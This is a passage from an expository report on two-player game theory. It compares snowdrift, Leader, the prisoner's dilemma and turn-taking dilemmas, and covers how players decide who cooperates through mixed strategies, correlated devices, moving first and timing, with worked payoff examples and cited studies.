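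When S + T = 2R, players who can't coordinate lose payoff only when both defect. *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes* (2021) gives the average payoff as p(2 − p)(b − c/2) when each member of a population cooperates with probability p. The factor p(2 − p) is the probability that at least one of two players cooperates. For b = 3 and c = 1, Doebeli and Hauert's formula gives a stable share of cooperators of 0.8, so the average payoff is 2.4, compared with 2.5 under full cooperation.

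Doebeli and Hauert call snowdrift a social dilemma because of this shortfall of 0.1. The shortfall is not evidence that mutual cooperation is better than taking turns, because both would average 2.5.

### When working together changes the cost

As a worked example, let each of two cooperators pay kc instead of c/2, and leave the other three payoffs alone:

T = b, R = b − kc, S = b − c, P = 0.

A lone cooperator does c units of work, and two cooperators do 2kc between them. The difference between the two totals is

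S + T − 2R = (2k − 1)c,

so S + T exceeds 2R when k is above 1/2. The lone cooperator's payoff exceeds R by (k − 1)c, so S > R when k is above 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, S + T is always 5.

| k | Work done by two cooperators | R | 2R | Ordering | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 5.5 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | T > R > S > P | Textbook snowdrift |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift |
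| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | T > R = S > P | Volunteer's dilemma |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | T > S > R > P | Leader |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | −2 | T > S > P > R | Battle of the Sexes, with the actions relabelled |

When k is below 1/2, working together reduces the total effort. Two people can carry a wardrobe downstairs in a few minutes, while one person might have to take it apart first. When k is between 1/2 and 1, the partners duplicate some of the work. *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation* (2007), a news article about Kümmerli's experiment, gives a shared project as an everyday example of the game, because someone whose partner does nothing is probably still better off finishing it alone. If both partners on such a project have to read the same background material before they can divide the writing, each does more than half of what one person would have done alone.

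At k = 1, the game is the two-player volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to provide the benefit and every volunteer bears the full cost. For example, two neighbours might both phone the electricity company about the same power cut. The second call takes as much effort as the first and achieves nothing, but it leaves the first caller no worse off, so the game is on the border between snowdrift and Leader.

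When k is above 1, cooperators get in each other's way. Two people who edit the same document at the same time, for example, may each spend longer reconciling the versions than one of them would have spent on the whole job. The game is Leader as long as kc is less than b, which here means k below 3. When k is above 3, R falls below P, and the game becomes Hero with the action labels swapped. Two people who both start the job then end up worse off than if neither had. Two technicians might undo each other's repairs for so long that they would rather have left the machine broken.

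Situations that biologists describe with the same game can differ in k. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2006), in *Asynchronous snowdrift game with synergistic effect as a model of cooperation*, list cooperative hunting and predator watching as examples. Two hunters who drive prey towards each other might each run less than half as far as a lone hunter. Two sentries scanning for the same predator might each lose as much feeding time as a lone sentry, which would put k near 1. FAO applies Chicken to both the maintenance and surveillance of common property such as irrigation systems. Two farmers can each clear half a ditch, but two guards on the same shift may largely duplicate each other's work.

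Hawk-Dove no longer satisfies S + T = 2R if doves lose something by sharing the prize. Suppose two doves display to each other before they share, and each loses d by displaying. R becomes V/2 − d, while S + T is still V, so S + T exceeds 2R by 2d. Any positive d therefore makes taking turns with the whole prize better than sharing it every time. With V = 1, C = 5 and 2 added to every payoff, d = 0.25 gives the snowdrift game with R = 2.25, and d = 1.5 gives Leader with R = 1. In general, the game is Leader when d is between V/2 and C/2. A dove would then rather give up the prize than display for half of it, but would still rather display than fight.

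### Diminishing returns and synergy in published models

The second cooperator's contribution can also vary in how much benefit it brings. In Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, every cooperator pays c. The first contribution produces a benefit b, which all members of the group share equally, and each further contribution is worth w times the one before. For two players this gives

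T = b/2, R = b(1 + w)/2 − c, S = b/2 − c, P = 0,

which is a snowdrift game when 1 > 2c/b > w. The second contribution brings the pair bw and costs c. It follows that S + T > 2R exactly when c > bw, that is, when the second contribution costs more than it is worth.

With b = 6 and c = 1, T, S and P match the running example and R is 2 + 3w. The textbook game has w = 1/6. Lowering w to 1/12 gives R = 2.25, and raising it to 1/4 gives R = 2.75. At w = 0 the second contribution is useless, and the game is the volunteer's dilemma.

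Hauert and colleagues illustrate diminishing returns with enzyme-secreting yeast. Food released by the first cell's enzyme may be critical for survival, but extra food is less valuable, and it becomes useless once the cells are saturated. If the extra food from a second producer benefits the two cells less than it costs to produce the enzyme, their total payoff is higher with only one producer. Whether real yeast meet this condition depends on the actual costs and benefits, which the example does not give.

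This model can reach the border with Leader, where R = S, but R would fall below S only if w were negative. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) exclude negative w from their two-player version in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* by requiring additional contributions to remain beneficial. Obstruction, in which a second cooperator does harm, therefore needs a different model.

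In other models, mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* mentions a variant in which everyone gets a larger payoff if the task is finished faster. If shared shovelling gets both drivers home early, and this is worth an extra e to each, R becomes b + e − c/2 and 2R exceeds S + T by 2e. The game is still snowdrift as long as e is below c/2. When e reaches c/2, R equals T, and a driver no longer gains by staying in the car while the other shovels.

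Kun and colleagues studied synergy, where a joint effort achieves more than the sum of separate efforts, in a version of the snowdrift game where one player sees the other's move before choosing. They found that both synergy and population structure, such as limited dispersal or group formation, were crucial for mutual cooperation to emerge, and that otherwise only one player did the work.

Doebeli and Hauert also describe a game in which players choose how much to invest. Each player's benefit depends on the pair's total investment, z, and the cost on the player's own investment, x. In one of their examples the benefit is 6z − 1.4z² and the cost is 4.56x − 1.6x². If the players can invest only 0 or 1, the game is a snowdrift game with T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0. Mutual cooperation has the larger total, since 2R is 6.88 and S + T is 6.24, even though the second unit of investment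 adds much less benefit than the first. If each player's benefit when both invest were below 6.08 instead of 6.4, they would do better by taking turns investing.

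## How do these games differ from the prisoner's dilemma?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, so neither has a reason to cooperate. In snowdrift and Leader, a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so the players have to settle which of them will cooperate. Some prisoner's dilemmas combine both difficulties, because the players would earn most by taking turns to cooperate while the other defects.

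### From the prisoner's dilemma to Leader in two steps

The ordering in the prisoner's dilemma is T > R > P > S. Swapping S and P in the running example with R = 2.25 gives a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2.25, P = 2 and S = 0. Defecting gains a player 0.75 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 2 more against a defector, so defection is dominant, meaning better in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players need to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion. They don't have to assume that the other player is rational or guess what the other will do.

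Restoring the original values of S and P gives the snowdrift game. Defecting against a cooperator still gains 0.75, but defecting against a defector now loses 2, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibria are instead the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, plus a mixed equilibrium. A player's best choice now depends on how likely the other is to cooperate. At R = 2.25, a player should cooperate if that probability is below 8/11 and defect if it is above.

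Lowering R from 2.25 to 1 then gives Leader. The best replies and the one-sided equilibria stay the same, but the threshold for the forecast falls to 1/2. The main change is that defecting now helps a partner who cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (T, R, S, P) | 3, 2.25, 0, 2 | 3, 2.25, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 2, 0 |
| Best reply to a cooperator | Defect | Defect | Defect |
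| Best reply to a defector | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Equilibria | Both defect | One cooperates, or both randomise | One cooperates, or both randomise |
| Effect of defecting on a partner who cooperates | −2.25 | −0.25 | +1 |

The reasons for defecting differ too. A player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect to take advantage of a cooperator or to avoid being the only one who cooperates. In snowdrift, only the first reason applies, because cooperating alone is better than joining in mutual defection. In Leader, even a player who cared only about the other's payoff would defect if the other were sure to cooperate.

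Moving first achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to either move is to defect and both players end up with P (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019, *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*). In snowdrift and Leader, however, a player who visibly defects first gives the other a reason to cooperate.

On the border between the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, S equals P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak prisoner's dilemma and describes mutual defection as its only equilibrium. This is a mistake, because one-sided cooperation is already an equilibrium there. The defector would lose by switching, and the cooperator would get the same payoff either way.

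### Why definitions of the repeated game add 2R > S + T

Many definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma include a condition beyond the payoff ordering. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, requires R to be greater than the average of T and S, so that players "cannot get out of their dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other". With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, players who take turns average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

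The condition is older than Axelrod's book. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published *Prisoner's Dilemma* in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the condition RCA, after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod. The encyclopedia states it in a weaker form that allows R to equal the average.

In many prisoner's dilemmas, the condition that S + T is less than 2R holds automatically. The encyclopedia describes Bill and Rose, who each own a cap and can either keep it or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, then P = 1, R = 2, S = 0 and T = 3. Here S + T equals R + P, which is less than 2R because P is less than R. The same is true whenever cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount. S + T can exceed 2R only if cooperating adds less to the pair's total payoff when the other player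 also cooperates.

Dropping the condition that 2R exceed S + T leaves the dilemma in place, because defection is dominant whenever T > R and P > S. Stark shows what happens when two players choose their moves for two rounds in advance. The only equilibrium is for both to defect twice, which pays each player 2P. Both would do better by cooperating twice, for 2R each, and, if S + T exceeds 2R, better still by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates, for S + T each. But whoever is due to cooperate can always gain by defecting instead. Taking turns is therefore hard to achieve, as mutual cooperation is, and Axelrod's phrase about getting out of the dilemma makes it sound easier than it is.

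The condition makes mutual cooperation the best result that two players can share equally. Molnar and colleagues say that their own definition, in which players are collectively best off when both cooperate, has this effect. The condition also makes results easier to interpret, because more cooperation then tends to mean higher payoffs. When S + T exceeds 2R, the share of cooperative moves can be misleading. Players who take turns cooperating and players who each decide by coin toss both cooperate half the time, but those who toss coins earn less.

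Even when players can take turns, they won't necessarily both want to. Babajanyan and colleagues set R = 1 and S = 0, so the usual condition becomes T < 2. They consider a player who can make a binding promise about how to respond to the other's move. If T = 3 and P = 0.5, this player could promise to defect against defection and to cooperate with probability 0.6 against cooperation. The other player then cooperates, because cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6 and defecting only 0.5. The player who made the promise expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 from taking turns, but the pair together gets 2.4 a round instead of 3.

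### The turn-taking dilemma

*Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* (Neill, 2003) studies games with T > R > P > S and S + T > 2R, which the usual condition excludes. The standard payoffs come from a story about two companies that each decide every period whether to release a new version of a product. A release costs 2. A company that releases alone captures the whole market, worth 9, and the other earns nothing. If both release or neither does, each has a share worth 3. Releasing counts as defection, so T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

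The companies average 3.5 by taking turns, 3 by never releasing and 1 by always releasing. To take turns, each must sit out every second period and earn 0, when releasing would have earned it 1. A company will sit out only if it trusts the other to sit out the next period. Coordinating is also difficult because both choose at once and antitrust law may forbid them to discuss their plans. If they can't coordinate and each randomises separately, Stark's formula gives 5/6 as the best probability of cooperating (not releasing), and each company expects about 3.08.

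In snowdrift and Leader, players need to coordinate to take turns, but they don't need this kind of trust. With T = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, the player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 2 and would get 0 by defecting as well. Each round of turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium, even if the players never meet again. In the turn-taking dilemma, no single round is an equilibrium, so whether players keep taking turns depends on how much they care about later rounds.

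In the turn-taking dilemma, mutual cooperation also depends on future payoffs, and the immediate temptation to abandon it is larger than under turn-taking. In every period, each company could gain 4 by defecting while the other cooperates. Under turn-taking, only the company sitting out is tempted, and it would gain 1.

Neill distinguishes this game from the alternating prisoner's dilemma, in which only one player acts at a time. For example, a vampire bat that has fed decides whether to share with a hungry one, and the roles may be reversed on another night. The bats need trust, but the situation determines whose turn it is.

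Exploitation also means something different. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, any defection against a cooperative partner exploits them. In the turn-taking dilemma, a fair partner defects half the time, and exploiting someone means taking more than one's share of the turns with the higher payoff.

The turns can also be unpleasant duties. Neill gives the example of dwarf mongooses, whose young males take turns watching for predators. One guard is enough, and guarding is dangerous. The example fits the turn-taking dilemma only if P > S, meaning that a mongoose is worse off guarding alone than if nobody guards. But Neill also says the whole group is at great risk when nobody guards. If that risk is great enough that a mongoose would rather guard alone, then S > P and the game is snowdrift with S + T > 2R. The animals would take turns the same way in either game, so observing them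 would not show whether they needed trust.

### Which strategies did well

Neill used a computer to compare strategies for the repeated game, assuming that players sometimes make a move by mistake. The simplest strategies depend only on the previous round. In a tournament of eight such strategies with a 1% error rate, unconditional defection came first, averaging 3.44 points a round. Alternating regardless of the other player's moves came second with 3.15, and Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move, scored 2.92.

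Some of the eight strategies were very generous, which could make defection look more successful than it would be against other rivals. The next test therefore paired each strategy with 10,000 randomly chosen rivals that remember two rounds, one rival at a time in a shared population. A strategy scored 1 if it took over from any starting share, 0 if the rival did, and something in between if the two coexisted or the result depended on their starting shares. Unconditional defection averaged 0.87. None of the other seven strategies reached 0.70, and Tit for Tat scored 0.57.

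Strategies built for taking turns did better. One cooperates after receiving T, defects after receiving S and tosses a coin after any round in which both players made the same move. When two copies fall out of step, they have an even chance of recovering in each round, so they need two rounds on average. This strategy scored 0.89, and a variant that always defects after mutual cooperation scored 0.92. Copies of the variant take longer to get back in step, but it exploits unconditional cooperators in half of rounds instead of a third.

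The same trade-off appeared among strategies with a memory of two rounds. Neill tested all 43,046,721 that cooperate with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 after each possible history. The winner, EXALT2, scored 0.986. Two copies of EXALT2 take turns until one defects out of turn by mistake. They then lose about 27 points, as much as in 11 rounds of mutual defection, before they are back in step. Other strategies lose 2.5 points before they recover. EXALT2 makes up for this by exploiting rivals that cooperate half the time against a constant defector. One such rival is Pavlov, which repeats its last move after receiving T or R and changes it after receiving S or P. Constant defection against Pavlov yields an average of (T + P)/2 = 4 points per round, compared with 3.5 from taking turns.

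These rankings assume that mistakes are extremely rare. They also depend on P being greater than S, because otherwise (T + P)/2 can't exceed (S + T)/2. In the running example, where S = 2 and P = 0, constant defection against Pavlov would average 1.5 and taking turns would average 2.5. The strategy that put EXALT2 first would therefore score lower than taking turns in snowdrift or Leader.

### Stark's partial cooperation dilemmas

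The turn-taking dilemma is one of three games that Stark calls partial cooperation dilemmas. The others are Deadlock (T > P > R > S) and Route Choice (T > P > S > R), provided that S + T exceeds both 2R and 2P in each. Defection is dominant in all three, but the total payoff is largest when exactly one player cooperates. The freeway and side road described earlier are a Route Choice game, which researchers have also tested with people.

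Each of these games has a counterpart among the anti-coordination games. Exchanging S and P turns one into the other.

| Defector's best reply is to cooperate (S > P) | Defector's best reply is to defect (P > S) |
|---|---|
| Snowdrift: T > R > S > P | Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S |
| Leader: T > S > R > P | Deadlock: T > P > R > S |
| Battle of the Sexes, relabelled: T > S > P > R | Route Choice: T > P > S > R |

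Here each heading gives the best reply to a defector.

Deadlock and Route Choice present no dilemma when played once, because their only equilibrium is efficient. The difficulty arises when they are repeated, because the players could share the larger total by taking turns, but each would have to accept S every other round.

Stark leaves out snowdrift and Leader because the outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects are already equilibria. When S + T exceeds 2R, these equilibria also have the largest total, so neither player has to act against their immediate interest to reach that total. At R = 2.75, snowdrift falls outside the class for a different reason, which is that the total is largest when both players cooperate.

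The exclusion makes sense for a study of how partial cooperation can arise when defection is dominant, but it leaves out the mixed equilibrium. In Leader at R = 1, players who randomise independently in equilibrium expect 1.5 points each per round, while taking turns would give them an average of 2.5. They lose that point because they cannot agree on roles, even though each would cooperate if the other were certain to defect.

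### From donations to Route Choice

All three partial cooperation dilemmas can come from a single change to the donation game, a common model of cooperation in biology. A donor pays c to give the other player b, where b > c > 0. Stark multiplies the benefit by w when both players donate, which gives

T = b, R = wb − c, S = −c, P = 0.

At w = 1, the two donations don't affect each other, and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When w is below 1, each donation is worth less if the other player also donates. S + T exceeds 2R when w is below (b + c)/2b. R falls below P when w is below c/b, and below S when w is negative.

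Neill's example of exchanging gifts fits this model. A gift costs the giver 4 and is worth 8 to the recipient, so b = 8 and c = 4. Neill supposes that each player loses 3 points to the inconvenience if the two gifts are duplicates or clash, like tickets to two events on the same evening. R then drops from 4 to 1, so w = 5/8. The table applies Stark's ranges to these gifts, with T = 8, S = −4 and P = 0 throughout.

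| Range of w | With b = 8 and c = 4 | Example | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b + c)/2b to (b + c)/b | 0.75 to 1.5 | w = 1, R = 4 | Prisoner's dilemma with 2R > S + T |
| c/b to (b + c)/2b | 0.5 to 0.75 | w = 5/8, R = 1 | Turn-taking dilemma |
| 0 to c/b | 0 to 0.5 | w = 1/4, R = −2 | Deadlock |
| Below 0 | Below 0 | w = −1/4, R = −6 | Route Choice |

Players who take turns giving average 2 in every row. In O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, which Neill also mentions, a wife sells her hair to buy a fob for her husband's watch, and he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Both gifts are useless, so w is 0 and the couple are on the border between Deadlock and Route Choice. When w is above 1.5, the gifts enhance each other enough to make giving the best reply to giving, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

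Stark takes w from Hauert and colleagues' model of diminishing returns. In that model, contributors also receive part of the benefit they produce, and the type of game depends on whether this part covers their cost. With b = 6 and w = 1/12 in Hauert's notation, a lone contributor gets back 3. At a cost of 1, the game is snowdrift with R = 2.25. At a cost of 3.1, a lone contributor gets back less than the cost, and the game is a turn-taking dilemma with T = 3, R = 0.15, P = 0 and S = −0.1. At a cost of 4, R is −0.75 and the game is Deadlock.

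## How can two players who meet once decide who cooperates?

Two players who meet once in snowdrift or Leader both prefer one-sided cooperation to mutual defection, but each wants to be the defector. If nothing distinguishes them, they can only randomise independently, so they will sometimes both defect. A shared signal or having one player move first can settle who cooperates.

### Randomising separately

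If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting pays pT + (1 − p)P. A player has no reason to randomise unless these are equal, which means that p(T − R) = (1 − p)(S − P), or

p = (S − P)/(S − P + T − R).

When both players cooperate with this probability, neither gains by changing alone, so this is the mixed equilibrium. Substituting p into either expression gives each player's expected payoff:

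(ST − PR)/(S + T − R − P).

In Leader at R = 1, each player cooperates with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1.5. Both defect in a quarter of meetings and both cooperate in another quarter, and in either case both would do better if exactly one of them cooperated. In the snowdrift game with R = 2.25, each player cooperates with probability 8/11, or about 0.727, and has an expected payoff of about 2.18. Both defect in only 7% of meetings.

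Lowering P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 0 to −2 makes players cooperate more often in both games. Their expected payoff rises from 2.18 to 2.21 in the snowdrift game but falls from 1.5 to 1.33 in Leader. This is because the equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of R and S, and R gets more weight when the other player cooperates more often. R is larger than S in snowdrift but smaller in Leader.

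### The best probability for both players

Suppose the players could agree in advance on one probability of cooperating, but still had to randomise separately. The expected payoff given earlier can be rewritten as

P + p(S + T − 2P) − p²(S + T − R − P).

If S + T exceeds both 2R and 2P, this expression rises and then falls as p goes from 0 to 1. Setting its slope to zero gives the best common probability,

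p = (S + T − 2P)/(2(S + T − R − P)),

which is the formula from Stark used earlier. When S + T is no more than 2R, the best probability is 1, as shown earlier. The table compares these results with a fair coin toss that decides which player defects.

| R | Game | Equilibrium p | Payoff | Best common p | Payoff | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | Snowdrift | 0.889 | 2.67 | 1 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
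| 2.5 | Snowdrift | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.25 | Snowdrift | 0.727 | 2.18 | 0.909 | 2.27 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Leader | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 1.5625 | 2.5 |

When the formula applies, the best probability of cooperating exceeds the equilibrium probability by (T − S)/(2(S + T − R − P)). This difference is positive because a lone defector earns more than a lone cooperator. In Hero, the lone cooperator earns more, so players cooperate too much in equilibrium.

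In Leader, moving from the equilibrium probability to the best one would gain each player only 0.0625. Each player's payoff would still be 0.9375 short of 2.5 because the two have to randomise separately.

Two players would not keep an agreement to cooperate with the best probability, because each could gain by defecting. In Leader, that probability is 5/8, and a player whose partner keeps to it expects 1.875 from defecting and 1.375 from cooperating.

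### Obeying a shared coin

Suppose the players agree that player 1 will defect on heads and player 2 on tails, and then both watch a coin toss. The agreement isn't binding, but each result assigns them one of the two one-sided equilibria, so a player who expects the other to follow the agreement does worse by breaking it. Following the agreement is therefore an equilibrium in every game with T > R and S > P.

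This is a simple example of a correlated equilibrium. In general, a chance device picks an outcome from a distribution that the players know, and suggests to each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that players need not deliberately use a device. If they start from the same probabilities for all events, including each other's choices, and all maximise their expected payoffs given what they know, their actions will follow a correlated equilibrium.

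A coin toss does not work in the turn-taking dilemma, as Aumann shows with T = 6, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players obeyed the coin, each would average 3, but the player chosen to cooperate would do better by defecting.

Even in snowdrift and Leader, obedience depends on each player expecting the other to obey. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) point out in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that ignoring the suggestions is also an equilibrium. If player 2 ignores the coin and randomises as before, player 1 gains nothing by following it.

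### When private signals do better

If two players use a public coin toss to decide who cooperates, they never both cooperate, which is a drawback when R is high. With T = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, the coin toss gives a higher expected payoff than the mixed equilibrium only if R is below 2.6. At R = 2.75, players who randomise separately expect 2.67 each, while players who use the coin expect 2.5.

Private suggestions can let players sometimes reach mutual cooperation. Aumann uses a Chicken game with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. A device picks mutual cooperation or either of the two one-sided outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and each player sees only their own instruction. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so defecting yields 7 rather than 6. A player told to cooperate thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so cooperating yields 4 on average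 and defecting yields 3.5. Both players therefore follow their instructions and expect 5 each, compared with 4.5 from a coin flip between the one-sided outcomes and 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, give the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff in Chicken when S + T is below 2R. The device picks each one-sided outcome with probability

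(T − R)/((S − P) + 2(T − R))

and otherwise picks mutual cooperation. At R = 2.75 these probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%, and each player expects 2.7. That is still less than the 2.75 from certain mutual cooperation, because some risk of meeting a defector is necessary to keep players from defecting when the device suggests cooperation.

When S + T equals 2R, the coin and a range of private devices give the same total payoff. When S + T is larger, as in Leader and the snowdrift game with R = 2.25, no device can improve on the coin's total, because the coin always produces an outcome with the largest total payoff.

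### Do people follow the suggestions?

Duffy and Feltovich had people play Chicken repeatedly against changing opponents, with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. Without suggestions about how to play, the mixed equilibrium described their behaviour fairly well. People followed suggestions more often when these came from a fair coin, worth an average of 6 to each player, or a private device worth 6.33, than when they came from a correlated equilibrium worth only 4.8 or a device that would have paid 6.8 but gave players a reason to disobey. People sometimes ignored even the better suggestions, but a simple wish to please the experimenter does not easily explain why they followed some kinds more than others.

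Players disobey suggestions partly because they doubt that the other player will obey. In Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), people playing Hawk-Dove were reluctant to follow some private suggestions when facing other people. They followed those suggestions when facing robots that always obeyed, even in a version where another person received the robot's earnings. A dislike of unequal payoffs would have made people reluctant in that version too, so it does not explain the reluctance well.

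Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, tested a coin that suggests moves in a Chicken game on the line S + T = 2R, with T = 17, R = 14, S = 11 and P = 2. People followed 78% of its suggestions overall, but 88% of those to cooperate and only 69% of those to defect. If the other player obeys, disobeying a suggestion to cooperate also lowers a player's payoff more than disobeying a suggestion to defect, by 9 rather than 3.

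Bone and colleagues suggest that some players disobeyed to reach mutual cooperation, which gives both the same payoff. Achieving fairness this way would lower payoffs more in Leader. At R = 1, refusing the coin's suggestion to defect reduces a player's own payoff by 2 and the partner's by 1.

### Moving first

The players don't need a coin if one of them moves first and the other sees the move. The second player will do the opposite, so the first gets T by defecting and S by cooperating, and therefore defects.

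In Leader, both players then do better than under mutual cooperation. The second player gets 2, compared with 1.5 if both randomise separately. In the snowdrift game with R = 2.25, the second player also gets 2, but would get 2.18 if both randomised separately. A Leader player who cannot go first would therefore still want the other to go first, whereas a snowdrift player in that position would prefer that neither could see the other's move.

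Van Vugt and Kurzban (2007), in *Cognitive and Social Adaptations for Leadership and Followership*, use this advantage to explain how leaders might emerge among animals. Two animals want to stay together but prefer different waterholes. If they go together, the one that prefers the chosen waterhole gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they separate, both get 0. An animal that sets off for its preferred waterhole therefore gives the other a reason to follow. The paper calls this game Leader. If insisting on one's preferred waterhole counts as defection, T = 3, S = 1 and R = P = 0, so the game is on the border of Leader as defined here because R and P are equal.

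Moving first helps only if the move commits the player. Van Vugt and Kurzban also describe hamadryas baboons choosing where to sleep. One baboon may set off in one direction, but if the others do not follow, it has to return and the process starts again.

### When a player may or may not see the other's choice

Unakafov and colleagues use the term transparent games for games between simultaneous play and a fixed order of moves, in which each player sometimes sees the other's choice in time to respond. In each meeting, player 1 sees player 2's choice, player 2 sees player 1's, or neither sees the other's. If the players are equally quick, each sees the other's choice with the same probability v, which cannot exceed 1/2. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* applies the same three cases to repeated games.

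A player who sees the other's choice does the opposite. What remains is how to act without seeing it. Suppose the other player always defects in that case. If I stands for neither player's name but for an unsighted choice, the comparison is simple: cooperating always leads to S, while defecting leads to T if the other player sees it and to P if neither sees. Defecting is better when

vT + (1 − 2v)P > (1 − v)S,

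which is the same as v > (S − P)/(S + T − 2P).

Unakafov and colleagues derive this threshold, which is written here in this report's payoff notation. Below it there are three equilibria, as in the ordinary game. In two of them, when unable to see the other's choice, one player defects and the other cooperates. In the third, both randomise. At or above the threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect unless they see the other defecting.

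In the running example, the threshold is 0.4 for any R. At v = 0.4, neither player sees the other's choice in one meeting out of five, and both then defect. Each player averages 2, which is more than the ordinary mixed equilibrium gives in Leader (1.5) but less than it gives in the snowdrift game with R = 2.25 (2.18). As v rises to 1/2, mutual defection disappears and the average rises to 2.5.

A difference in speed can decide who leads. Suppose the slower player sees the faster one's choice in 70% of meetings, the faster player sees the slower one's in 10%, and neither sees the other's in the remaining 20%. If the faster player cooperates whenever it cannot see the slower one's choice, it gets 2 in each of those meetings, which adds 1.8 to its average payoff over all meetings. If it defects instead, it gets 3 in the 70% of meetings where the slower player sees its choice and at least 0 in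 the 20% where neither sees, which adds at least 2.1. The only equilibrium is therefore for the faster player to defect and the slower one to cooperate when they cannot see each other's choice.

This gives players a reason to be quick. Unakafov and colleagues argue that evolution would favour the shortest possible reaction time in these games, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma players usually do better by waiting to see what the other does. If all players are equally quick on average, random variation in their reaction times decides who leads in each meeting.

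### When players choose their own timing

Players may also decide for themselves when to move. For example, the two drivers at the intersection could get an extra chance to pull out before they play the ordinary game. Pulling out is visible and final, but a driver who waits can still pull out later. If neither pulls out at the first chance, they play the ordinary game's mixed equilibrium.

| What happens at the first chance | Driver's payoff in Leader (R = 1) | Driver's payoff in snowdrift (R = 2.25) |
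|---|---|---|
| Pulls out alone | 3 | 3 |
| Waits while the other pulls out | 2 | 2 |
| Both wait | 1.5 | 2.18 |
| Both pull out | 0 | 0 |

The decision about timing has the same ordering of payoffs as the original game, so it is another Leader game in Leader and another snowdrift game in snowdrift. It has two equilibria in which one driver goes at once and the other waits, and a mixed equilibrium in which they become leader and follower by chance. In the mixed equilibrium, adding the timing decision raises the expected payoff in Leader from 1.5 to 1.71 but lowers it in snowdrift from 2.18 to 2.13.

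As the number of chances grows, the expected payoff approaches 2 in both games. A driver who always waits eventually gets S when the other pulls out, and in the mixed equilibrium no other plan can do better. The drivers still pull out at the same moment in about one meeting out of five, which is why they average 2 instead of 2.5. The model has no penalty for waiting, and adding one would reduce their payoffs further.

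The drivers in this example are identical, but real players often have different reasons to hurry. Van Vugt and Kurzban suggest that animals that use energy faster get hungry sooner, start moving first and so determine when the group moves. This difference can decide which animal leads even when neither is stronger or better informed.

### Must identical players choose alike?

The players in a symmetric game have the same payoffs and the same information. If they are equally rational, it may seem that they must reach the same decision, which would rule out one-sided cooperation. In *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) trace this argument to Rapoport and to Douglas Hofstadter, who applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players are bound to choose the same action, they should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each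 a higher payoff than mutual defection.

In Leader, this reasoning leads to a poor result. When R = 1, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, which is less than the 1.5 from randomising and less than either would get from one-sided cooperation.

Sasidevan and Sinha's version does better. They assume that rational players choose the same strategy, but this can be a probability of choosing an action, so the players may still act differently. Each player then picks the probability that is best when both use it. In Leader this is 5/8, as derived above, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5625.

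The difficulty is that one player's choice does not cause the other's. Ken Binmore objected that the earlier arguments considered only outcomes in which both players act alike, in effect treating two separate decisions as a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their approach allows all four outcomes. But it still requires both players to cooperate with the same probability, and a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability 5/8 does better by defecting. The players' similarity does not require 5/8 either, since they are also alike in the mixed equilibrium, where both cooperate with probability 1/2.

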